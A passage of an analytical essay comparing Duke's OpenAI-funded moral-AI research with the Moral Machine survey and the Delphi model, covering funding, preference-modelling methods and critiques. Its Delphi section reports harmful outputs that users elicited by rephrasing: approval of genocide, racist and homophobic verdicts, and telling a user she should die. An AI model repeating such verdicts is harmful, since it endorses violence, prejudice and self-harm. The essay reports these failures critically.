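# Duke's moral AI research compared with the Moral Machine and Delphi

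## The OpenAI grant to Duke and the comparisons it prompted

Machine ethics is the attempt to build computers that take moral considerations into account when making decisions or giving advice. Engineers can write moral principles into a program directly, or ask many people what they judge to be right and build the program from their answers. Three research projects took the second approach. In the Moral Machine, an online survey from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), visitors chose whom a self-driving car should spare when it could not spare everyone. Delphi, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, gave verdicts on everyday moral questions from users. At Duke University, the Moral Attitudes and Decisions Lab (MADLAB) studied how people think doctors should choose between patients who need the same kidney.

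The Duke work drew press attention in November 2024, when the news site TechCrunch reported, citing a tax filing, that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was funding research at the university on AI and morality. Some writers cited Delphi as a warning to the Duke team. Whether that warning applies depends on how much the projects have in common.

### What OpenAI paid for

The grant is titled "Making Moral AI". eWeek, quoting a Duke press release, reported that it aims to develop algorithms that predict what people will judge to be right in medicine, law and business when the "morally relevant features" of a case conflict. These features are facts about a person or an act that people think should affect the decision, such as how urgently a patient needs a transplant and how many years the patient would gain from it. These two conflict when the sickest patient would gain the fewest years.

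Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a professor of practical ethics, is the principal investigator, and Jana Schaich Borg of Duke's Social Science Research Institute is his co-investigator. They direct MADLAB together and wrote the book *Moral AI* with Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist and longtime collaborator.

Crowley (2024), in *OpenAI funds AI with morals?*, put the grant at $1 million over three years. Two thirds of that money appears in the public tax returns of OpenAI's nonprofit parent, which, like other American nonprofits, must list its grants. OpenAI's *Form 990 (2022)* lists a payment of $333,333 to Duke for "Research Support", out of $363,333 in total grants that year. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 lists a second payment of the same amount, for "Research AI Morality". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed that return on 13 November 2024,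 and the press reports followed within two weeks.

Three payments of this size would make up the $1 million, but the third is harder to find. The OpenAI Foundation's *Form 990* for 2024 (the nonprofit has since changed its name) lists 22 grants to American organizations, none of them to Duke. The rest of the money may have come in another year, or from OpenAI LP, which the nonprofit controlled and which Duke names as the funder.

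The sources also disagree about when the grant ends. heise online's *Predicting moral decisions* and ForkLog's *OpenAI Backs Research into AI Morality*, which both relied on TechCrunch, give 2025 as the end date. Duke University's own entry, *Making Moral AI*, lists the grant as running from 1 July 2022 to 30 June 2026. Duke's dates are the better evidence. The grant may have been planned for three years, ending in mid-2025, and then extended by a year, which would explain the difference, but this is a guess.

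Sinnott-Armstrong would not discuss the work in 2024. According to ForkLog he declined to comment, while heise online had him telling TechCrunch that he was not allowed to talk about it. The two versions differ in a way that matters a little, since only the second implies that somebody had set terms. (heise online also described the grant as paying for a professorship, which looks like a mistake: Duke classes it as a research grant.)

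His colleague has been more forthcoming. Schaich Borg, in *A vision for the co-evolution of human and artificial moral intelligence*, an undated set of slides that names OpenAI among the funders, described a tool that the team was developing and called a "moral GPS". It would work roughly like this:

1. A user compares pairs of options and marks which is morally better.
2. An algorithm builds a model of that user's moral views from the answers.
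3. The user inspects the model and corrects it, at a time when they are calm and can think.
4. Later, when the user faces a real decision, the tool warns them if their choice departs from the model they approved.

Step 3 only works if the user can understand the model, and Schaich Borg committed the team to interpretable methods rather than "black box models", whose inner workings nobody can read. She also thought users might discover in the process what they think and why. The team had applied the approach to kidneys and was extending it to other scarce medical resources and to job applications and promotions. The uses she listed cover medicine and arguably business, but not law, the grant's third field.

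### Judgments, principles and votes

Descriptive ethics studies what people judge to be right, while normative ethics studies what is right. If a survey found that 80 percent of respondents would give a kidney to a parent of young children before a patient without children, that would be a descriptive finding. Whether hospitals ought to favor parents is a normative question, and the 80 percent could be wrong about it. The stated aim of the OpenAI grant, to predict judgments, is purely descriptive. Using a moral GPS to warn a doctor that a choice is out of line requires the normative assumption that the predicted judgment deserves some weight.

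The Duke researchers had a reply to this difficulty before OpenAI funded them. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *How to Use Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Human Moral Intelligence* describes a grant of $205,147 that Schaich Borg directed from 2018 to 2020. She and Sinnott-Armstrong observed that ignorance, confusion and partiality often distort moral judgments. They argued that a computer could avoid these faults and so help people toward an idealized judgment, which is the one a person would make if informed, rational and impartial. They did not want it to replace human judgment, and they insisted that humans stay in the loop.

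This narrows the gap between descriptive and normative ethics but does not close it, because somebody still has to decide what counts as a distortion. Ignorance is an easy case, since few people would defend a choice they made because they misread a patient's chart. Partiality is harder because most people think a mother may save her own child before a stranger's, and an algorithm that removed all partiality would remove that conviction too.

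Projects also differ in where a machine's ethics comes from. In a top-down approach, the builders give the machine general moral principles to apply to cases. A Duke team tried this with the trust game in the Bass Connections project *How to Build Ethics into Robust Artificial Intelligence (2017-2018)*. In this economics experiment, one player sends money to another, who receives a larger sum and decides how much to return. The team derived its algorithms mainly from game theory and ethical theory, but refined the theory using participants' ratings of how moral the moves were. Its own example of a top-down approach therefore relied partly on ordinary people's judgments.

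A bottom-up approach trains a machine on many judgments of particular cases without giving it any principles. Delphi, for example, learned patterns from 1.7 million judgments supplied by its developers.

A hybrid approach combines principles or chosen moral categories with learning from people's judgments. Researchers might decide in advance that medical urgency may count and race may not, then let an algorithm learn from people's choices how much weight to give urgency. Conitzer had proposed similar work in an earlier $200,000 Future of Life Institute project, *How to Build Ethics into Robust Artificial Intelligence*. He objected that some AI systems choose by consequences alone, whereas people also care about rights, family roles, past promises, motives and intentions. He wanted to build these considerations into AI systems by combining methods from several disciplines.

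To learn how people weigh such features, researchers often use pairwise comparison, in which they show people two options and ask which should be preferred. For example, they might ask whether a kidney should go to patient A, who will die within six months without it and would gain five years from it, or to patient B, who can wait three years and would gain fifteen. If the survey doesn't let people answer "treat them equally" or "I cannot decide", the question is a forced choice.

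One common way to turn the answers into a model is to give each patient a score S, which adds up the patient's features after multiplying each by a weight. The model then converts the difference between two scores into a probability that the respondent picks A:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(S_A − S_B))

If the two options score equally, the model gives a 50 percent chance that a person chooses A. The chance rises to about 73 percent if A leads by one point and about 88 percent if it leads by two. The computer adjusts the weights until these probabilities fit the choices people made. An interpretable model is attractive because a reader can look at the weights and see, for example, that a year of waiting counts for half as much as a year of life gained. But the model assumes that people weigh features and add them up, and some people may not.

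The last step, aggregation, combines many people's judgments, or models of them, into one decision. Templeton World Charity Foundation lists this among the goals of the 2018 project, along with measuring how much groups differ. The choice of method can decide the outcome. For example, three people might score the same two patients for a kidney, with two favoring A by one point each and the third favoring B by five. A majority vote gives the kidney to A, while averaging the scores gives it to B by one point. The three people's judgments don't determine which procedure is fair, so whoever builds the system makes a normative choice here, even if every earlier step was descriptive.

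### The lessons from Delphi

Of the articles about the grant, Meter.net's *OpenAI funds research on artificial intelligence morality* discusses the lessons of Delphi most fully. It lists four, and other outlets repeat parts of them. Meter.net is a consumer technology site with no special standing in ethics.

Meter.net wrote that Delphi could tell that cheating on a test is wrong but began to approve of plainly unethical behavior once a user rephrased the question. If a hospital's tool had the same weakness, two doctors could describe the same patient in different words and get opposite advice.

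Meter.net also says that AI systems learn mostly from Western data, and so reproduce the values of educated, industrialized societies and neglect other cultures. Its example is that Delphi rated heterosexuality as more morally acceptable than homosexuality. This is good evidence that a model picks up prejudices from the people it learns from, but weak evidence that those prejudices are Western, since disapproval of homosexuality is if anything stronger in much of the rest of the world. AI News' *OpenAI funds $1 million study on AI and morality at Duke University* (2024) made the broader point that morality is hard to put into an algorithm because culture, personal outlook and society all shape it. It also raised the question of who gets to choose the moral framework for such a tool, and concerns about its use in defense and surveillance.

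Meter.net attributed the wording failures to a deeper problem, which is that AI systems are statistical machines with no true understanding of ethics. AI News likewise said that they recognize patterns but lack the understanding that ethical reasoning requires. eWeek thought it a "long shot" for current technology to grasp the nuances of moral judgment, particularly where emotion plays a part. The lack of understanding is the hardest of the lessons to test, because two people can agree about every answer a system gives and still disagree about whether it understands anything. Researchers can check whether its judgments stay the same across cases that differ only in ways that should not matter.

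There is no agreed ethical theory for a machine to follow. Meter.net wrote that philosophers have argued over ethical theories for thousands of years, and heise online also pointed to their long disagreement. Meter.net described Anthropic's Claude as leaning toward Kantian absolutism, which holds that some acts are wrong whatever their consequences, and ChatGPT as leaning toward utilitarianism, which holds that the right act is the one that does the most good overall.

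This objection applies directly to a top-down approach, because its builders have to pick the principles. It is much weaker against the stated aim of the Duke grant. Predicting that most people would give the kidney to patient A doesn't require deciding whether Kant was right, just as forecasting an election doesn't require a theory of good government. The disagreement over principles matters again once somebody uses the prediction as advice or has to say what an idealized judgment leaves out.

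In her slides, Schaich Borg instead presented Delphi as a sign of promise, since human raters found its answers to ethical questions acceptable 92 percent of the time. She concluded that human and AI moral judgment both need help and might help each other. The 92 percent figure is compatible with what journalists found when they rephrased questions, because a model can do well on questions its developers chose and still do badly on ones the public devises to trip it up.

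### Where the Moral Machine comes in

Meter.net, eWeek, heise online and AI News do not mention the Moral Machine. Meter.net discusses only one earlier project from outside Duke, Delphi, and the other three name none. AI News comes closest to the Moral Machine with its example of an algorithm choosing between two bad outcomes for an autonomous vehicle, which is the scenario that survey uses.

In method, though, the Moral Machine is closer to the Duke work. Both ask people to choose between two options, whereas Delphi's users typed in a question and read a verdict. The Duke team has also written with Edmond Awad, who led the Moral Machine study. "Computational Ethics", a 2022 article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* listed on the Kenan Institute for Ethics' *MADLAB* page, has 21 authors, with Awad first and Conitzer, Schaich Borg and Sinnott-Armstrong among the others. Schaich Borg uses the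 article's title as the name of a new field, which she says is motivated by the hope that AI and human morality can develop together. Since the article appeared in the year the OpenAI grant began, the Duke team would have known the Moral Machine's strengths and troubles firsthand by then.

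## The Moral Machine: forced choices about self-driving cars

The Moral Machine was a public website that its makers called a "serious game". *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) shows one of its screens, with two drawings of a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. In the first, the car stays on course and kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. In the second, it swerves and kills its three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. Visitors answer the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking on one of the drawings. The choice is forced because there is no button for treating both groups equally.

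Each session had 13 dilemmas. One was entirely random, and the other twelve tested each of six factors twice: species (humans or pets), number of lives, age, gender, fitness and social status. Three more factors varied at random: whether the car had to swerve to spare a group, whether the group's members were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Each group had one to five members, drawn from 20 characters including a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. There were about 26 million possible dilemmas, so hardly anyone saw the same one twice. This meant the survey could not measure response instability, which is how often a person changes their answer when shown the same case again.

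After the last dilemma, the site showed visitors which character they had spared most and how their priorities compared with other people's, and prompted them to share the result on social media. The site went viral, as the researchers had hoped. Between June 2016 and December 2017, it collected 39.61 million decisions from 2.3 million users in 233 countries and territories.

These users chose to take part. About 586,000 gave demographic details, and only 27 percent of those were women. Most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. When the researchers reweighted the American answers to match census data, the direction and order of the effects stayed the same, except for one of the weakest. Reweighting corrects for the shortage of women and older people, but not for any other differences between people who enjoy this sort of game and everyone else. Awad and colleagues warned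 policymakers not to treat the data as definitive evidence of what societies want.

### Reading the results

The study measures a feature's effect by how much it changes the chance that respondents spare a character, averaged over everything else that varied. In an invented example, 1,000 screens set women against men, and respondents spare the women on 560 and the men on 440. The effect of being a woman is then 0.56 − 0.44 = 0.12. Because the other factors vary at random, the women are no more likely than the men to be crossing legally, so legality can't explain the gap.

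The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The age effect was 0.49, so respondents spared the younger group about three times out of four. They had weaker preferences for sparing people who crossed legally, people of higher status, fit people and women.

An average like this doesn't show how much respondents differ from one another. An age effect of 0.49 could arise because everybody favors the young to about the same degree. It could also arise if half the respondents always saved the young while the other half ignored age and so split evenly. In the second case, half the respondents would want cars to ignore age.

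### Three clusters of countries

Awad and colleagues calculated the nine effects separately for the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, and then grouped countries with similar results. They found three clusters:

- The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe.
- The Eastern cluster contains Japan and Taiwan along with Islamic countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
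- The Southern cluster contains Latin America, France and some territories with French influence.

The preferences for sparing the young and for sparing people of high status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Southern respondents also cared less about sparing humans over pets, and more about sparing women and fit people.

Some of these differences correlate with national conditions. Respondents from countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers, and those from countries with more economic inequality favored high-status characters more strongly. A machine trained on answers from the more unequal countries would learn a preference that inequality may have caused.

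Preferences in the survey differed between clusters mainly in strength and much less in direction. Respondents' gender, age, education, income, politics and religion did not divide them into groups with opposite preferences either. For example, men and women both favored sparing women, though women did so more strongly. The survey therefore supports only a weaker version of the warning, made by commentators on the Duke grant, that there is no single morality for a machine to learn.

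But the car's choice also depends on how strong each preference is. Suppose two countries both prefer to save more lives and younger lives. Each gives every life one point and adds a bonus for youth, which is 1.5 points in the first country and 0.5 in the second. If the car must choose between one child and two elderly people, it should save the child in the first country, by 2.5 points to 2, and the elderly people in the second, by 2 points to 1.5.

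### A vote by 1.3 million models

In a 2017 paper, the Duke researchers Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and Schaich Borg, with two co-authors, raised the possibility of modeling many people's moral values and letting the models vote. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017), which Awad co-authored, did this with 18.3 million Moral Machine answers from 1.3 million people.

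They first described each outcome by 23 features, such as the number of girls or elderly men in it and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. For each voter *i*, the computer then found a list of weights, βᵢ, that best fitted that voter's choices. As in the kidney model described earlier, the gap between two weighted scores gives the chance that the voter prefers outcome x to outcome z:

P(x over z) = Φ(βᵢ · x − βᵢ · z)

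Φ, the cumulative normal curve, takes the place of the logistic formula in that model.

Running 1.3 million models would take too long in an emergency, so the researchers averaged their weights in advance into a single summary model. For each new case, the system uses the average weights to score the available outcomes and picks the one with the highest score. The researchers proved that, if votes follow the summary model, almost any reasonable voting rule would pick the same outcome.

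That proof applies only after the averaging, which is itself a normative choice. Averaging can let a minority with intense preferences win, as in the earlier example of three people and a kidney.

To test the shortcut, the team compared the summary model's choices with a vote among a sample of the individual models. The two agreed in 98.2 percent of cases with two options and in 95.1 percent of cases with ten. This supports the averaging, but it doesn't show that the individual models predicted each person's choices correctly. The team could not check that, because nobody knows how the 1.3 million people would have voted on the new cases. The individual models may be inaccurate, because each voter had given about 14 answers, fewer than the number of weights to be learned. In a simulation with 20 features, even 30 answers per voter led to the correct winner only 74.6 percent of the time.

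Noothigattu and colleagues replied that much of the noise cancels out when one averages over so many people, because careless clicks in one direction offset careless clicks in the other. This works for random errors, but averaging doesn't remove a prejudice that most voters share.

They made fairly modest claims for the system, calling it a proof of concept that can arguably make "credible" decisions. They meant it to be used only when every technical way out has failed and the law doesn't settle the matter. They also hoped to add ethical or legal principles later and keep the vote as a fallback, which would turn a bottom-up approach into a hybrid one. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023), which used models of whole countries as the voters, also cautioned that its results did not show such models were fit to automate moral reasoning.

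### What people choose when they can choose equality

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that the forced choice had produced some of the Moral Machine's findings. They surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, in samples chosen to resemble the two populations. Half had to choose which group a car should save and which it should kill. The rest could also choose to treat the two groups' lives equally. Of those forced to choose between men and women, 87.7 percent saved the women. Of those who could choose equal treatment, 97.9 percent did.

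They compare this to a hypothetical survey that forces people to choose between black and white victims. The totals might well reveal a racial bias, but that would not mean anyone wanted self-driving cars to act on it.

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues objected that the wording made the third option more attractive, because the first two mentioned killing and the third did not. They suggested that "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would have described the third option just as accurately. Bigman and Gray had run a second study with a more neutral third option, and support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions. It remained high for several personal features, including gender (92.6 percent) and status (84.7 percent).

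The Moral Machine team also had unpublished data from 585,531 users who had adjusted sliders after their session to show how much each factor should matter. The midpoint meant equal treatment, and it was the most common setting for gender and fitness, which fits Bigman and Gray's result. The team conceded a clear gap on social status, where users had favored high-status characters in the dilemmas but asked for equality on the slider. On the age slider, however, users still wanted to save the young.

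The real disagreement between the two sides is therefore about age, since about 80 percent of Bigman and Gray's respondents wanted children and elderly people treated equally. Even if neutral wording lowered that figure by the full 27 points, a narrow majority would remain. The slider data has a weakness too, because each slider started at an estimate of the user's preference based on their choices in the dilemmas, and people tend not to move far from a starting point. The team also argued that anyone who wanted age-blind cars could have ignored age when choosing, and that the age effect would have vanished if millions had done so. But it would have vanished only if nearly everyone had ignored age. If half had, the effect could still have been about 0.5.

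I think Bigman and Gray have the stronger argument on gender, fitness and status, and that age is unresolved. A survey that never offers equal treatment as an option is a poor way to find out whether people want it. Duke's kidney studies let respondents flip a coin instead.

### Realism, popularity and the German rules

Many people find the dilemmas absurd. They ask why the car is going so fast near a crossing and how it knows that a pedestrian is an executive. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, in *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out Problem*, accept that the scenario is unrealistic but defend it as a simplified model of a real trade-off. Every maneuver shifts small risks between passengers, pedestrians and other drivers, and over millions of miles the shifts add up. One make of car might kill one passenger for every two pedestrians, while another might kill one passenger for every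 seven pedestrians. Regulators have faced such a choice before, and many banned rigid "bull bars", which protected a vehicle's occupants but put other people in more danger.

This is a good reason to ask the public about trade-offs, but a weaker reason to use these particular answers. Respondents knew exactly who would die. Someone who would save a child over an adult in that situation may not want a car to weigh ages when the risk to each is one in a million. Bonnefon and colleagues note that organ transplants need less simplification because the public can readily understand most of the criteria hospitals use, which gives the Duke project an advantage.

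Another objection is that a popular choice may be wrong. Noah Goodall, a transportation researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*, complained that the public recommended some unethical actions, "such as prioritizing dogs over criminals". The published ranking does put the dog just above the criminal.

Bonnefon and colleagues answer that people who dislike a car's ethics won't buy it, and then nobody gets the safety benefits. They don't say whether policymakers should follow public opinion or try to change it, only that policymakers must know what it is. Their point about sales is right in practice, but it gives buyers a say that pedestrians don't have. In earlier studies by the same three researchers, participants thought a car should value passengers and pedestrians equally, yet preferred to buy one that put its passengers first. A manufacturer worried about lost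 sales would have to build the car its customers consider less ethical.

A commission appointed by Germany's transport minister had already written rules for self-driving cars in *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), which iMOVE Australia, a transport research centre, summarizes. The commission put human life first, as the survey's respondents did, but ruled out any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable. Awad and colleagues accepted that governments need not follow the public on this, but predicted a strong backlash when a car sacrifices a child. If Bigman and Gray are right about age, the backlash may be milder than predicted.

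The commission decided which features may count before anyone weighed them, whereas the Moral Machine showed respondents all nine and measured how much each one affected their choices. Duke's researchers would ask the public to decide which features may count.

### Putting the dilemmas to language models

*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024; published in *PLOS ONE* in 2025) tested 52 language models on the same kind of dilemma. They included versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1, Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5, Google's Gemini 1.0 and 1.5 and its Gemma models, and Meta's Llama 2 and 3. Each model had to pick one of two outcomes in thousands of written scenarios. The researchers calculated the nine effects for each model and its overall distance from the human averages, where zero would be a perfect match.

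A version of GPT-4 from January 2024 came closest to human preferences, at a distance of 0.6, while two small Gemma 2 models were farthest, at about 2.0. Many models showed the same preferences as people, but much more strongly. GPT-4 had effects above 0.9 for sparing humans over pets and for sparing more lives, compared with about 0.6 for people. Others reversed human preferences, including Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet, which favored less fit and lower-status characters.

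Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, extended the work to 75 model configurations, adding the Chinese families Qwen and DeepSeek. Larger models were closer to the human averages, but a tenfold increase in size cut the distance by only about 21 percent. Models that reason at length before answering also did better, especially small ones. Takemoto argued that the models can't have memorized the answers, because there are too many possible scenarios. But they could have learned from the survey's widely reported findings that people favor the young. Nearly all these models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results offer little direct evidence about the newest ones.

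It is also doubtful that a smaller distance means better ethics. A model could match people exactly on five factors but ignore age, gender, fitness and status, roughly as the German commission would want. Using the rounded human effects for those four (0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3), its distance would be √(0.25 + 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09), or about 0.6. That is no better than GPT-4, and part of that distance would come from lacking a bias toward the rich that Moral Machine users disowned when they used the sliders.

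## Delphi: a language model trained on everyday moral judgments

Unlike the Moral Machine, Delphi let users describe any situation. It answered "helping a friend" with "it's good" and "helping a friend spread fake news" with "it's bad". Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI (AI2) and the University of Washington built Delphi. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues gave the fullest account of it in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025.

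The Delphi team had two reasons for taking a bottom-up approach. Machines struggle to apply general rules when they conflict, as "don't lie" and "don't hurt your loved ones" do when the truth would hurt a partner's feelings. Learning from many people's judgments also leaves researchers less room to impose their own values. The team traced the idea to the philosopher John Rawls, who in 1951 proposed showing people a variety of cases and looking for the patterns behind their judgments, but never tried it.

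### Norm Bank and the model

The team made Norm Bank, its collection of 1.7 million judgments, by merging four existing datasets:

- Social Chemistry supplied about 1.5 million examples, based on rules of thumb such as "it is kind to protect the feelings of others".
- Moral Stories supplied 144,000, from short stories in which a character behaves well or badly.
- Social Bias Frames supplied 28,000, from online posts that crowdworkers had checked for offensive or prejudiced content.
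- ETHICS supplied 21,000, from simple scenarios with a clear answer.

The total overstates how many judgments people made. Social Chemistry contains about 292,000 rules of thumb, which the team multiplied by turning them into questions, adding context or reversing them. For example, they reversed one rule to read "it is rude to protect the feelings of others" and paired it with the answer "no, it is kind". These variations help a model handle different phrasings but add no new judgments.

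Delphi started out as T5-11B, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which had already learned from a large body of web text. Three of Delphi's authors and another researcher had given it extra training on common-sense questions in an earlier project. The Delphi team then trained it on Norm Bank. Training of this kind normally adjusts the parameters to maximize

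Σ log p(j | s)

where s is a situation, j is the judgment recorded for it, and p(j | s) is the probability that the model gives that judgment in reply. The sum runs over all the training examples. It rewards the model for giving the recorded answer, whether or not that answer is right.

Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi matched crowdworkers' labels 92.8 percent of the time on examples not used in its training. They measured this by asking three crowdworkers whether each of 1,000 answers was plausible and taking the majority view. This is an easier test than asking people to judge the situation without seeing Delphi's answer, since someone who would have said "it's rude" may well accept "it's bad".

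OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 60.2 percent on the same material, or 82.8 percent with some worked examples in the prompt. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored 79.4 and 79.5 percent without examples. These scores are now out of date, and the comparison favored Delphi even at the time, because Delphi had trained on more than a million examples in the same format. A handful of examples raised GPT-3's score by over 22 points, so part of Delphi's lead probably came from being trained on the kind of answer the test required.

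Most of what Delphi used to judge situations probably came from its training before Norm Bank. With only 0.1 percent of Norm Bank's training examples, or roughly 1,400, it reached 86.9 percent accuracy on an automatic version of the test. The full dataset raised this to 93.2 percent.

Delphi could also adjust its answers to context. It classified killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. The team wrote 259 such situations and compared Delphi's answers with people's. Whenever extra context made people more or less approving, Delphi's answer moved in the same direction, but the size of the change matched in only 74.5 percent of cases.

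### The public demo

AI2 opened Delphi to the public on 14 October 2021, according to The Verge's *The AI oracle of Delphi uses the problems of Reddit* (2021). (AI2 (2021) dated the release to November in its newsletter, but press reports had appeared before then.) Each answer came with a link for sharing it on Twitter, and the site had more than three million visits within weeks. That figure comes from a New York Times article reprinted as Jordan News' *Can a machine learn morality?*

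Users soon found that small changes of wording could reverse a verdict:

| First wording | Answer | Second wording | Answer | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring an "urgent" phone call | Rude | Ignoring a call "when you can't speak at the moment" | Okay | The Verge |
| Drunk driving | Wrong | Having a few beers while driving "because it hurts no-one" | Okay | The Verge |
| Having an abortion | Okay | Aborting a baby | Murder | The Verge |
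| Killing one person to save 100 | You should | Killing one person to save 101 | You should not | Jordan News |

The change in the first row is sensible, and it depends on the same sensitivity to wording as the other changes. The Verge found that adding "if it makes everyone happy" led Delphi to approve almost any immoral act. Adding "without apologizing" had the opposite effect, and Delphi labeled even making pancakes without apologizing as rude.

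Kelsey Piper of Vox asked Delphi "should I commit genocide if it makes everybody happy", and it answered "you should". Low (2021) reposted her article as *How Well Can AI Reflect Human Ethics?* The racist answer about "a black man walking towards you at night" appeared in a Futurism report that is kept in the AI Incident Database. The Verge reported Delphi's verdict that being straight is more morally acceptable than being gay, which Meter.net later cited as a warning to the Duke team. In the New York Times article, a software developer asked whether she should die so as not to burden her friends and family, and Delphi answered that she should.

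AI2 added a disclaimer within days and soon made users tick three boxes before they could ask anything, according to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*. The end of the New York Times article, reproduced by the blogger apicciano in *Can Artificial Intelligence Learn Morality?*, describes how "Delphi says" became "Delphi speculates" in the answers and the site began warning people not to use the output as advice. By the time Dazed published *An 'ethical' AI trained on human morals has turned racist*, the team had reportedly updated the software three times, and Delphi's answer to the genocide question was "It's wrong".

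### Where the errors came from

The Verge blamed the internet, arguing that programs like Delphi absorb what they find there, including nasty beliefs. AI Weirdness' *Stealing a giraffe from the zoo* similarly described Delphi as trying to predict how "the average internet human" would answer. This explanation leaves out Delphi's direct training on Norm Bank. Many of the situations in Norm Bank came from Reddit, but as The Verge itself pointed out, the judgments came from crowdworkers, who were told to answer according to American moral norms. Most of them were educated, white and living in the United States.

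Some of Delphi's cultural mistakes more likely came from the crowdworkers than from web text. For example, Delphi called eating with the left hand in India "normal", although many people there consider it unclean. An American who had never thought about the matter would probably call it normal too. Delphi's verdict that Somalia is "dangerous" more likely came from web text, since Norm Bank mostly deals with everyday behavior and seldom with countries.

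Jiang and colleagues provide better evidence about prejudice against groups of people, from a test based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They combined 38 statements about rights with 213 identities, such as women or homeless people, to make 8,094 prompts like "poor people have the right to own property". They counted every failure to affirm a right as bias. Delphi failed on 1.3 percent of the prompts. It failed most often on identities defined by wealth or class (6.07 percent) and made no errors on gender or sexual orientation.

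Many of these failures may have come from how Delphi interpreted the wording rather than from prejudice. It may have treated the original prompts as claims about the world as it is, where poor people often cannot exercise their rights. When the team changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the failure rate fell to 0.2 percent.

The team then made an improved model, Delphi+. They took 78,131 questions that users had typed into the demo, most of them about race, gender or other identities, and asked crowdworkers to correct Delphi's answers. Adding these corrections to the training data reduced failures on the original prompts from 1.3 to 0.7 percent. The commentators who blamed the web were probably right about this kind of error. Norm Bank probably had too few examples about these groups, so the model relied on what it had learned from the web. If the crowdworkers' own prejudices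 had caused most of the failures, adding more of their judgments should not have nearly halved them.

The verdict on gay people is more complicated because it came from a separate tool that compared two statements. Delphi had learned to make such comparisons from crowdworkers who picked the less ethical of two actions. The tool apparently couldn't answer that the two were equally acceptable, so it forced a choice, as the Moral Machine does. This may explain why a model that affirmed every right for gay people in the later test still ranked them lower here, but it doesn't excuse the answer, since Delphi could have picked the other option. The Verge noticed that the tool seemed to have disappeared from the site soon after the launch.

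Delphi's genocide verdict could have arisen without a prejudiced source. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Norm Bank had few examples that weighed enormous harms against benefits, but it had many in which a good purpose excuses an act. A model could learn from these that happy outcomes make things acceptable, without learning that some acts are too terrible to excuse. Probably nobody, on Reddit or elsewhere, believes in killing one person to save 100 but not to save 101, so that inconsistency looks like a failure to learn any consistent rule about numbers.

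No one knows how much each source contributed overall. Researchers could test this by training the same model on judgments from different groups and asking each version the same questions. The team's published experiments varied the model's size and the amount and complexity of the training data, but not who made the judgments.

### Can a machine's verdict be merely descriptive?

In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) objected to the whole idea behind Delphi, so better training data would not have satisfied them. The Delphi team had presented their model as descriptive ethics. Talat and colleagues replied that a moral judgment prescribes how people ought to act, so a machine that issues moral judgments is normative whatever its makers intend. Unlike a survey, which can report that people disagree, Delphi had to turn their disagreement into one verdict, often on a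 situation that nobody had judged.

Talat and colleagues also objected to averaging people's moral judgments. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton showed that the average of many guesses at an ox's weight came very close to the true weight. This works because the ox has a weight that a scale can measure. Talat and colleagues argued that morality has no comparable measure, and that the average view is often just the majority's. For example, hostility to Roma people is a majority view in parts of Europe, and a model trained on judgments from there could learn it. Societies have abandoned such views through argument, but people can't argue with Delphi. They can't hold it to account either, because its verdicts belong to no particular person.

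Jiang and colleagues say that they designed Delphi to predict people's judgments and that they do not endorse the judgments in Norm Bank. They also reply to critics, citing Talat and colleagues among them, who think any such project must fail because people disagree about morality. They point to research in law, anthropology and psychology that finds a good deal in common between people's moral systems. This is a fair reply to the claim that there is nothing general to learn, but it doesn't answer the objection about averaging, because a view that everybody shares could still be wrong.

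Both sides are partly right about whether Delphi describes moral judgments or makes them. "Most American crowdworkers would call this rude" is a description, and it can be true even if the crowdworkers are mistaken. "It's rude" doesn't mention the crowdworkers, and a user who has asked for a verdict will naturally take it as one. Talat and colleagues are therefore right about the demo, and changing "says" to "speculates" only partly fixed the problem. But their argument doesn't show that predicting moral judgments is always normative. A program could predict what a particular group would say, name the group and show how far its members disagree.

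The repairs make the descriptive defense harder to sustain. By counting every departure from the Universal Declaration as an error, the team judged Delphi by how people should think. If most crowdworkers had denied some group a right, Delphi would have been marked wrong for predicting their view accurately. The team accepts that machine morality needs principles as well as judgments, which is reasonable but no longer purely descriptive ethics. The team points out that Rawls came to a similar view, later arguing that principles of justice should correct people's judgments as well as the other way round.

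### Adding Gert's rules

The team went further in this direction with a hybrid version of Delphi. It uses ten moral principles, such as "do not kill" and "do not cause pain", from the philosopher Bernard Gert, whose work the Duke team has also used. The system works as follows:

1. It rewrites the situation in several ways and splits it into parts.
2. Delphi judges the whole situation, the rewritten versions and the parts.
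3. Another program infers likely causes and effects, and rules based on Gert's principles turn these into further verdicts.
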